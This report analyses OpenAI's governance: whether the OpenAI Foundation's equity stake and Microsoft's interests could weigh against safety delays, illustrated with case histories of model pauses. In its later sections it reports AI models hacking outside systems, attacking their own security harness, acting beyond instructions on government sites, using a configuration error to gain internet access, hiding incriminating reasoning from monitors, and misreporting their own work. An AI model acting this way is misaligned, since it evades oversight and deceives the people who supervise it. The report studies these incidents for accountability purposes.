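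| The Rockefeller Brothers Fund leaves fossil fuels | 6.6% of the portfolio | No visible loss |
| The OpenAI Foundation orders a delay that lowers the company's value by 5% | Almost the whole endowment | $9.5 billion, or 5% of the stake |

Trustees who sell shares at the market price can reinvest the money, whereas the OpenAI Foundation would bear the loss from a delay and has almost no other investments to offset it. This is the strongest reason to doubt that divestment is a precedent for an expensive delay. None of the three campaigns includes a clear example of a charity knowingly giving up 5% of its endowment.

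### Selling shares and changing conduct

The case for accepting the loss is stronger for OpenAI than for a university, because divestment probably does little good. American university endowments total about $1 trillion, but traders buy and sell more than $500 billion of American shares on an average day. One university's sale is therefore unlikely to make it harder for an oil company to raise money. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff found that every university committee whose report they reviewed expected a proposed divestment to have no effect or to risk doing harm.

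Harvard University chose not to divest because it wanted to "favor engagement over withdrawal", reasoning that a shareholder can encourage a company to behave better. The OpenAI Foundation can halt a release directly, so the same reasoning supports using that power.

Changing one company's conduct does not always change the outcome. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff illustrate this with a university that refuses to finance a natural gas rig. If other investors finance it, the rig goes ahead. If nobody does, customers may turn to cleaner wind power or to dirtier coal. Likewise, a halt at OpenAI does little good if customers switch to a rival's equally dangerous model.

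Even so, the foundation has a much better chance of reducing harm than a university selling shares on a stock exchange. If a divestment does little more than make a statement, almost any serious cost is hard to defend, but directors can defend a far larger cost when they have good evidence that a halt will let researchers fix a dangerous fault.

### How closely the loss must match the purpose

Schanzenbach and Sitkoff are skeptical of divestment. They argue that a university may divest for nonfinancial reasons only if doing so fits its purpose of research and education and the effect on its investments is reasonable. A helpful test is whether the university could have spent money directly on the same cause. On that basis, they think the large universities that broadly divested from fossil fuels for nonfinancial reasons, three at most, probably breached their duties. They would be stricter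 than the Baltimore court about money that donors gave for particular uses. They think divesting that money for any outside motive breaches the duty of loyalty, even if divesting costs nothing.

Yet they think a court would let the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, sell its fossil fuel shares, even though the sale would not affect the companies and would leave the club's investments less diversified. Avoiding fossil fuels is central to the club's purpose, so even a significant cost could be reasonable.

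The OpenAI Foundation is more like the Sierra Club than Harvard because it has a single mission, which includes reducing the risks of AGI. Harvard's endowment pools more than 14,000 funds that donors restricted to uses such as scholarships and medical research, and it would be hard to show that divesting from oil served all of them. The foundation already funds work on AI safety, and it could clearly spend grant money on making a dangerous model safer. It can therefore also give up some share value for that purpose.

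The Sierra Club example also has limits. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff imagine an environmental charity whose divestment costs it an extra percentage point a year and leaves it with only ten investments. They doubt that its trustees could justify spending so much to make a statement when the charity had other pressing needs. Over ten years, that cost would reduce the endowment by nearly 10%, about twice the loss in the OpenAI example. The foundation is already far less diversified than that charity, so its directors could not justify a $9.5 billion loss as a gesture and would need evidence that the delay would make people safer.

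Courts may also be more lenient toward a delay than toward a divestment. They usually defer to a university's decisions about teaching and research but examine its investment decisions more strictly. A university that closed a profitable laboratory because it was unsafe would be making a decision about research, even if the closure reduced its income. Halting a dangerous model looks much more like closing the laboratory than selling oil shares.

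Schanzenbach and Sitkoff warn that trustees could abuse this distinction by relabeling an investment as part of a charity's program. Yale, for example, developed a wind farm through its endowment and later transferred it to the university's facilities office. The foundation would invite that criticism if it described its ordinary shares as part of its program, but not if it described only its Class N stock that way.

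A delay also affects other people's money. When the Rockefeller Brothers Fund sold its oil shares, the other owners of those companies suffered no noticeable loss. In the OpenAI example, Microsoft, employees and other investors would bear $33.1 billion of the loss, with no charitable purpose to offset it. But because of the mission-only rule, they would have less cause for complaint than Baltimore's pensioners had.

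## Whether a stake like Microsoft's makes the foundation one more investor

Microsoft owns about as much of OpenAI as the foundation does, so a delay that lowers the share price costs them similar sums. The foundation could still judge a delay differently from Microsoft, because the share price isn't all that matters to either owner. Microsoft also sells services to OpenAI and backs one of its rivals, while the foundation has a mission and the power to choose the company's directors.

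### Two stakes of nearly equal size

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company and the foundation held 26%. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake at about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's then-recent funding rounds, Microsoft would have held 32.5%.

Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% in OpenAI as of March 31, 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Its annual filing for the year to June 30 put the stake at about 25%, which is worth about $213 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion.

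The new figure can also be used to check the estimate of the foundation's stake, which was 22.3% based on the March funding round. If the foundation's percentage shrank in the same proportion as Microsoft's, it fell to about 24%. Investors may not have paid for all their new shares by June, and rounding could explain part of the gap. At 24%, the foundation would lose about 8% more from a delay than in the earlier examples.

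If a delay lowers the company's value by 5%, Microsoft loses about $10.7 billion and the foundation loses between $9.5 billion and $10.3 billion. The two owners might fare differently if OpenAI collapsed and paid out what was left. Microsoft disclosed that its "liquidation rights and priorities" differ from its ownership share, so it might receive more or less than 25%, but it did not disclose which.

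The foundation also holds a warrant, so OpenAI expects it to be "the single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. The foundation may therefore gain more from rapid growth than Microsoft does.

### What Microsoft earns besides its shares

Microsoft took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its reported revenue of $331 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the following quarter, about 11% of its revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

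OpenAI matters even more to Microsoft's AI business. Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI supplied about 70% of that business's revenue in the year to June, according to 杨's *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* ("Microsoft's AI revenue relies heavily on OpenAI, whose share may reach 70%"). Microsoft has not disclosed how much of that revenue is payment for cloud computing and how much is its share of OpenAI's sales.

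The two companies agreed new terms at the restructuring and changed them again six months later, when Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement:

| Term | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Until 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
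| Sales through other clouds | Restricted until AGI | Allowed, though products normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | An additional $250 billion | No change announced |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue under their revenue-sharing agreement, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The companies have not published the agreement's cap.

The October terms gave Microsoft a reason to welcome some delays. It would lose its exclusive rights and revenue share once the panel verified AGI, so a pause that postponed AGI could have prolonged both. Under the April terms, the revenue-share payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

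Because the end date is now fixed, a delay tends to cost Microsoft money. Each $1 billion of OpenAI's sales that slips from 2030 to 2031 costs Microsoft $200 million, unless OpenAI's payments would have reached the cap anyway.

Microsoft's cloud income is safer during a short delay. Researchers repairing a model still need computers, and OpenAI kept using its computing power for safety work during the August pause. A delay long enough to leave OpenAI short of cash would be worse for Microsoft, to which OpenAI owed $6.0 billion in unpaid bills at the end of June.

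### How much each owner depends on OpenAI

Fortune reported that Microsoft's market value passed $4 trillion on the day the restructuring closed. A delay that cost Microsoft $10.7 billion would take less than 0.3% of that value, but it would cost the foundation nearly 5% of its wealth.

The loss might not even appear in Microsoft's profits. Microsoft valued the whole group of investments that includes OpenAI at $12.0 billion in its June 30 accounts, using a method that does not follow market prices. A fall in the stake's market value from $213 billion to $202 billion would not by itself require a write-down.

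Because the foundation depends on one company, an ordinary delay would hurt it more, but so would a disaster at OpenAI. Suppose a risky release had an even chance of doubling OpenAI's value or cutting it by 80%. On average, the company's value would rise by 10%. Microsoft would gain $213 billion or lose $170 billion, and would still have its other businesses either way. The foundation would end up with about $380 billion or $38 billion.

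A charity that wanted to protect its future grants would have good reason to refuse that gamble, even if it didn't care about safety. Microsoft could more easily accept it. The warrant weakens this reason for caution because it pays off only if OpenAI succeeds enormously, but the foundation would still risk losing most of its endowment.

### When their interests in a delay diverge

Each owner's interest in a delay combines the effect on its shares with everything else it cares about:

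Microsoft's gain = change in the value of its OpenAI shares + change in its income from OpenAI + change in the value of its other businesses and investments

The foundation's gain = harm the public avoids − benefits the public loses by waiting + public value of any change in grants

The last term in the foundation's formula represents the forgone-grants argument. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) must disregard that argument if the ban on weighing stockholders' financial interests covers the foundation's own shares.

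In an earlier example, a delay cost 5% of the company's value, and an accident would destroy 30% of that value and do $10 trillion of harm to the public. Suppose the accident would also cost Microsoft $100 billion in its other businesses, since Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into its own products. If its income from OpenAI stayed the same, Microsoft would want the delay only if it made the accident at least 6.5 percentage points less likely:

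$10.7 billion ÷ ($63.9 billion + $100 billion) ≈ 6.5%

The $63.9 billion is Microsoft's share of the 30% fall in OpenAI's value. An investor with no other business at risk would need a reduction of about 17 points, so Microsoft would be more cautious than most of OpenAI's stockholders. If each grant dollar does a dollar of good, the foundation would need a reduction of less than 0.1 points to make up for the lost grants.

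Microsoft might also gain when OpenAI slows down. It is free to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and it has invested in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) recorded a $3.2 billion gain on that investment. If a delay led customers to leave OpenAI for Anthropic and Microsoft gained a similar amount, that would cover less than a third of a $10.7 billion loss. But if the delay lowered OpenAI's value by only 1%, Microsoft would lose $2.1 billion on its OpenAI shares and come out about $1 billion ahead.

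The foundation has no such hedge, and its mission gives it no reason to want a delay that merely moves customers to a rival. The two owners can therefore disagree in both directions:

| Delay | Microsoft's interest | The foundation's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely to prevent an accident that could ruin OpenAI | For | For |
| Expensive, with no safety benefit and no gain for Microsoft's other businesses | Against | Against |
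| Expensive, but makes a catastrophe one percentage point less likely | Against | For |
| Cheap, with no safety benefit, but sends customers to Anthropic or Microsoft | For | Against |

Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's technology, which under the October 2025 terms extended to some models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. Neither company has said publicly whether a halt by OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would stop Microsoft from offering the halted model. If Microsoft could still offer it, the foundation could lose money from a delay without keeping the model off the market.

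### Who can dismiss the company's directors

Neither Microsoft nor the foundation gets a stockholder vote on a delay. Microsoft's formal influence would come mainly through the company's directors, but only the foundation's Class N stock carries the power to appoint them.

Not For Private Gain warned that stockholders could dismiss a director for seeming too devoted to the mission. Dismissal takes a two-thirds vote. The foundation's stake helps to block such a vote, but it is less than the one-third needed to block it alone if every stockholder voted.

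If every share has one vote, the foundation has 22.3% of the votes, Microsoft has 25%, and everyone else has 52.7%. Without Microsoft, the other stockholders cannot reach the two-thirds of all shares needed to dismiss a director, even if they all vote together. Microsoft can therefore protect a director the foundation supports, or join nearly all the others to remove that director. This gives it some informal leverage over the board, though nothing suggests it has threatened to use it.

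The rest of the certificate limits what a successful vote could achieve. Stockholders can dismiss at most one-third of the board in twelve months, which would be three directors if the board consists of the nine people who also sit on the foundation's board. The foundation would choose the replacements and could appoint three people with the same views. The stockholders would then have to wait before dismissing anyone else.

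Dismissing directors also wouldn't lift a halt, because the company's stockholders don't vote on who sits on the SSC. D'Angelo and Nakasone could lose their seats on the company's board and still serve on the committee.

Class N stock can keep Microsoft from running OpenAI, but it doesn't make the foundation's directors put safety first. Its protections work equally well for directors who care mostly about the company. Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the foundation's directors were loyal to the company first, the power over appointments would mainly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The group cited a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

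### How a stock market listing would change this

On the day the restructuring closed, Altman said a listing was "the most likely path", given how much capital OpenAI would need, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. A listing that increased the number of shares by 10% would dilute the foundation's stake from 22.3% to 20.3% and Microsoft's from 25% to 22.7%. The other shareholders, with 57%, still could not dismiss a director without Microsoft.

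That would change if Microsoft sold a little under half of its shares. The other stockholders would then own more than two-thirds of the company and could, in theory, dismiss directors even if Microsoft and the foundation both objected. In practice they would struggle to do so, because many small investors in listed companies never vote. If the rule requires two-thirds of all shares, not voting has the same effect as voting to keep the director.

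A listing would also make it easier for the two owners to sell their shares, which could leave them in very different positions. If Microsoft sold all its shares, it would still have its cloud contract, revenue share and technology rights, so it would be a supplier and competitor with no stake in OpenAI's share price. The foundation would keep its Class N stock and its mission even if it sold all its other shares, but a delay could no longer reduce its grants by lowering the share price.

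Until then, a daily share price would make the cost of a delay much harder to ignore. If the foundation's directors announced a halt, they could see an estimate of the loss within hours. The price would reflect what investors expected to earn, but the directors would have no comparable figure for the harm the halt might prevent.

A public listing would also make it easier for shareholders to sue. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporate statute, holders of $2 million in shares of a listed PBC can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit. They would now need roughly $17 billion in shares. The mission-only rule should still protect a genuine safety decision, but directors might face more suits over whether a decision was really about safety.

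The foundation can limit some of these changes. According to Not For Private Gain, the state agreements require the company to get the foundation's written approval before creating any other stock that can vote on directors. The group wants OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights will also survive a listing.

### The charge that it is a corporate foundation

Many large companies fund charities named after them, and these corporate foundations often make grants that also improve the company's reputation. When OpenAI's restructuring closed, Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, compared the OpenAI Foundation to a corporate foundation. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he called the foundation's control over the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence of the nonprofit "ever imposing its values on the for-profit".

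The word "ever" was too strong. The nonprofit's directors had dismissed Altman in November 2023, although he returned within days. The SSC has also formally requested a delay twice, which shows that it uses its power. But it met no pushback, so the requests don't show that it overrode the company's wishes.

The legal comparison is also weak, because a typical corporate foundation has no authority over the company that funds it, while this one appoints the company's whole board and can halt its products. Weissman's point is stronger when applied to the foundation's directors, since nearly all of them also help run the company and could leave the foundation's powers unused.

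*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* makes a similar objection. Ebrahim writes that it is hard to see how directors who serve on both boards "might oversee themselves", and expects a stock market listing to increase the pressure to make money for shareholders.

Ebrahim also confuses ownership with control by inferring from the foundation's 26% stake that the nonprofit's board "has given up nearly three-quarters of its control". By that reasoning, Microsoft would have slightly more control than the foundation, but Microsoft cannot appoint any directors. The foundation did give up a good deal of control in the restructuring, but its share of the equity doesn't measure how much.

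Ebrahim prefers two other models. When Health Net, a California health insurer, became a for-profit company in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation. The nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which has been a public benefit corporation since 2016.

Either model would weaken outside investors, but a larger stake would also put more of the charity's money at risk. If the OpenAI Foundation owned 80% of OpenAI, a delay that lowered the company's value by 5% would cost the foundation $34 billion instead of $9.5 billion. Directors inclined to count lost grants would then have a stronger reason to refuse the delay. Health Net's arrangement avoids part of this problem if the people who depend on the grants don't also decide how to run the company.

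### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI put nearly all the foundation's directors on the company's board, an overlap that its critics dislike. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to let the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success "advance together". According to Fortune, Taylor also wrote that both the business and the foundation would advance the mission.

This is a reasonable account of many decisions. A model that helps doctors diagnose patients can benefit the public, increase OpenAI's revenue and raise the value of both Microsoft's and the foundation's shares. Directors who sit on both boards also know more about the company's models than outsiders and can settle questions faster.

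The argument that commercial success advances the mission is weaker for safety. The attorneys general barred the company's directors from considering stockholders' financial interests on safety issues, and OpenAI agreed. That rule would be unnecessary if commercial success and the mission always advanced together.

Shared growth can also make such a conflict harder to notice. Directors who have seen the share price and the grant budget rise together for years may start to treat the price as a measure of progress on the mission. Microsoft is less likely to make this mistake because it has no such mission.

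### What equal stakes imply about conduct

The two percentages are a good guide to how much money each owner loses when OpenAI's share price falls, but not to how either will respond. Microsoft's contracts and its investment in Anthropic can change its financial interest in a delay by billions of dollars, and the foundation's directors have duties to the public that Microsoft's directors do not.

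Those duties don't guarantee that the foundation will act differently from other investors. Its directors could neglect them, and some have business ties that might make them sympathetic to investors. If they judged every delay by its effect on the share price, the foundation would behave like an investor with unusually concentrated holdings and a control right it rarely used.

Most decisions wouldn't show whether that had happened. A delay that prevents a likely disaster benefits Microsoft as well as the public, so ordering one is weak evidence of independence. In the example of the $10 trillion accident, the foundation's directors could best show their independence by ordering a delay that would reduce the risk by between 0.1 and 6.5 percentage points. Microsoft would lose money by supporting such a delay, while the public would gain far more than the lost grants were worth. If the directors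 repeatedly refused delays in that range, Weissman's comparison with a corporate foundation would be hard to dispute, whatever powers the Class N stock gave them.

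## Delay decisions at OpenAI and what was weighed

OpenAI has delayed or paused models several times since 2025, but outsiders know little about how it reached those decisions. Managers usually announced them, and OpenAI has apparently released no votes, minutes or estimates of what a delay would cost. The public evidence is mainly company statements, press reports and a few lines of court testimony.

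### From a test result to a halt

The fastest decisions do not involve directors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch the company's most capable models during training and testing. If a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That leaves no time to estimate how a pause would affect the share price, and stopping one training run would hardly change the price.

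Decisions about a whole model involve more people. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the SSC oversees the decision. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability level during development, even one it never plans to release.

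The SSC can then require more safeguards or halt a release, and the foundation's full board can replace company directors who resist. But financial concerns could influence the outcome much earlier. The Safety Advisory Group's members work for the company, and many employees own its shares. Managers set the launch dates and decide how to present the risks. The mission-only rule clearly covers the company's directors but may not cover managers. The SSC might never learn that someone had proposed a delay and dropped it because of the cost.

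Managers have simpler reasons than lost grants to oppose a delay, such as revenue and competition. The argument about lost grants is more likely to come up on the foundation's full board, which is responsible for both the grants and the company.

The written policy left managers a good deal of discretion in 2026. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September that OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework did not mention the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also intended to add safeguards for Critical models before any model reached that level, but its Astra model reached it before OpenAI had added them.

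In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. California can fine the company up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. The promise to stop further development of a Critical model appears only in the older framework, so breaking it apparently carries no such fine. Even if it did, the maximum fine would be about one ten-thousandth of the $9.5 billion that the foundation would lose if a delay reduced the company's value by 5%.

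### Who sits on the two boards

Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its most serious security incident.

| Director | Boards | Business ties that critics have listed |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Both | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | OpenAI's chief executive; owns stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with it |
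| Adam D'Angelo | Both | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer; owns shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Both | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Both | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | None |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | None |
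| Nicole Seligman | Both | None |
| Zico Kolter | Foundation only | None |
| Paul Christiano | Foundation only | Joined after Not For Private Gain made its list; worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |

The details come from Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card*. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on documents from Musk v. Altman, including a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, own Cerebras shares. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, and OpenAI has been negotiating to buy power from it.

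Some of these ties could make a director reluctant to slow OpenAI down. A long halt in training, for example, might reduce its need for chips and electricity. Customers' interests are more mixed, because a bank wants better models soon but could suffer badly from an unsafe one. A director who shared these private interests, which are unrelated to charity, could cite lost grants as a more respectable reason to oppose a delay.

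OpenAI describes all the outside directors on its June 2026 list as independent. The state agreements require a majority of the company's directors to be independent but let the company's board decide whether an outside tie matters. If independence means only not working for OpenAI, every director except Altman is independent.

### The safety committee and its staff

When Kolter joined the board in 2024, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) also included Taylor, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Altman, according to OpenAI. Altman left the committee that September, so he no longer helps review his own decisions as chief executive. D'Angelo and Nakasone are still members.

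Christiano joined on September 9, 2026. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend, and he has evaluated advanced models for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government job, he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

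Christiano's views on risk make him unlikely to support the forgone-grants argument. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that developers should improve their safety measures, "including slowing development as necessary".

If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, a delay that led to a $9.5 billion loss would reach the earlier break-even point by lowering the one-year risk from Christiano's 4% to about 3.988%. Christiano stressed that his figures are subjective, and they cover the whole industry. A delay at OpenAI alone might not reduce the risk even that much if its rivals kept going.

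The foundation has no known staff for the SSC's part-time directors, and as of September it had no chief executive. The company must provide the staff and resources the foundation needs, free of charge, but the contract governing this support is not public.

*OpenAI Report Card* counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the July incident. Its head of safety systems announced his departure the same month, and Saachi Jain now holds that position.

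Without its own analysts, the committee depends on the company for both evidence of danger and estimates of what a delay would cost. If managers brought a detailed forecast of lost revenue and a vague description of the risk, part-time directors would struggle to check either. Christiano can interpret test results himself, but he still depends on the company to show him the relevant ones.

### Altman's removal in 2023

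On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. The dispute was about trust and did not hold back any model, but it is the only known occasion when OpenAI's directors openly weighed the company's survival against the mission. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, reportedly said that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

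The financial pressure came mostly from employees and investors. Altman's removal jeopardized a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a valuation of about $86 billion. Nearly all the staff threatened to resign, and many intended to follow Altman to Microsoft. The directors agreed to reinstate him after five days, and the share sale later went ahead at a valuation of more than $80 billion. Toner left the board. Of the directors who voted to remove Altman, only D'Angelo still serves.

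The directors gave way even though they had the legal power to dismiss Altman and no large block of ordinary shares to protect. A long safety halt could provoke similar threats. Today's board would have a stake to protect, worth about $190 billion at the March 2026 valuation, and could persuade itself that giving way would save the grants.

### The open-weight model in 2025

In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a company cannot take it back if it proves dangerous. Altman gave that as a reason for the tests and did not say how long they would take. OpenAI released the model on August 5, 25 days after he announced the postponement. The company had already moved the launch from June to later in the summer, apparently for research reasons.

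Altman announced the delay himself and did not mention the company's value. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the delay. It probably cost OpenAI little, because a model that is free to download brings in little revenue directly. It also did not deter investors, who bought employees' shares three months later at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion that spring.

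The nonprofit had not yet received its 26% stake, so its directors had less financial reason to object to the delay than they would today. The episode shows that OpenAI would postpone a product for safety tests, but it provides little evidence of how much forgone grants influence such decisions.

### What Kolter told the court

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, and a delay followed.

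Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. A committee can ask for another week of tests without accusing anyone of recklessness, and managers can agree without conceding that the model was unsafe. Because such a request isn't a veto, outsiders who count vetoes would miss it.

The committee may have met no pushback because managers respected its judgment, or because it asked only for short delays that cost little. The testimony quoted in Not For Private Gain does not include the names of the models or the dates, reasons or length of the delays. Readers therefore cannot compare the delays with changes in OpenAI's valuation or tell whether anyone considered the share price. Not For Private Gain called the testimony encouraging but asked OpenAI to publish these details.

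### The Astra pause

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different lengths of time:

| Work that OpenAI stopped | Length of the stop |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI restored them in stages |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
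| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements | Began August 7; a significant part was still paused on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted August 28 |

In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks well, which can also teach it to cheat or ignore restrictions.

Astra had not taken part in the July incident, but its hacking ability gave OpenAI a separate reason for caution. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its framework required. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical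 model. It released GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI's managers appear to have made these decisions. OpenAI did not mention any order from the SSC in its statements about the pause and the release, although it had said the committee would oversee its investigation of the July incident. The Preparedness Framework required safeguards for Astra but did not specify which ones, so managers had to decide how much protection was enough. The potential losses from waiting could have influenced them.

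OpenAI considered some costs. It wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It did not mention the share price or the foundation's grants.

OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. Yicai's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("OpenAI slams on the brakes, pausing frontier model training for two weeks"), a Chinese news report, reported that investors were disappointed with the company's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic. OpenAI's operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

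Altman reassured readers that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases. This limited the immediate loss of revenue, because OpenAI was mostly delaying products that customers were not yet waiting for.

Some evidence suggests that the pause was useful. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident to see whether models would attack the security systems around them instead of solving their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of disguised requests for hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. But Astra was a new model with different training, so the pause may not explain much of the improvement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which makes Astra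 harder to monitor.

### A second pause and a canceled launch

On September 23, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and promised that it would do so again, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). He argued that competition did not excuse rash decisions and that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%.

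Taken literally, that principle rules out the forgone-grants argument whenever a model could cause a catastrophe, because no amount of charity would make the risk acceptable. But it would also rule out releasing any model with even a tiny chance of causing one. OpenAI's standard for releasing Astra was that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and directors still have to decide how much risk that allows.

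Two days after the speech, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its latest models. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI later attributed the pause instead to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). To strengthen its defenses during the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1.

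Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) put the pause at 11 days. If that is right, the pause began around September 20, so training had already stopped when Altman spoke at the United Nations.

On September 28, with training still paused, OpenAI cancelled its planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had found in tests that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models instead of fixing Astra for a later launch.

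This decision is the best evidence so far that OpenAI will give up revenue for safety. The model was weeks or even days from release and was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. Neither Zeff nor Beaumont reported that the model had caused an accident.

The decision still came when a release would have been unusually embarrassing. AI executives were due at the White House the next day, and lawmakers wanted the industry to slow down, though President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Jain explained the decision publicly, and neither report credited it to the SSC or mentioned the share price. The cancellation did not drive investors away. OpenAI raised money in November at a much higher valuation than in March.

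### Why OpenAI postponed its listing

OpenAI reportedly weighed its valuation when it delayed its stock market listing. In June, before the security incident, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company might wait because Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In August, a day after OpenAI explained its training pause, its finance chief, Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

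Altman gave a different explanation in September. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reported that he ruled out a 2026 IPO because the company had a lot to do, including "what is going to be required for safety and alignment". He called it an "ill-advised moment". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that Altman did not blame the markets.

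Safety may have become an additional reason over the summer. But if the June report is right, OpenAI was already considering a 2027 listing for financial reasons, so the postponement is weak evidence that it gave up money for safety. The delay does show that Altman was willing to make the foundation wait longer before it could easily sell shares.

The listing could also affect later safety decisions. If tests gave worrying results shortly before the first day of trading, a halt might force OpenAI to lower its share price or postpone the sale. Managers would have had much less to lose from the 2026 pauses.

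### OpenAI's compliance record

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms of the state agreements. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated compliance as partial on one term, uncertain on another, and undetermined on two whose deadlines had not passed. OpenAI met one of those deadlines by appointing Christiano. The other was for its first annual report on progress toward the mission.

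The group judged OpenAI potentially noncompliant on the remaining three terms: the mission-only rule, the resources it owes the foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. Its doubts about the mission-only rule rested mainly on the July incident. OpenAI had missed chances to prevent it, but that doesn't prove anyone put profit first, since staff may have misjudged the danger.

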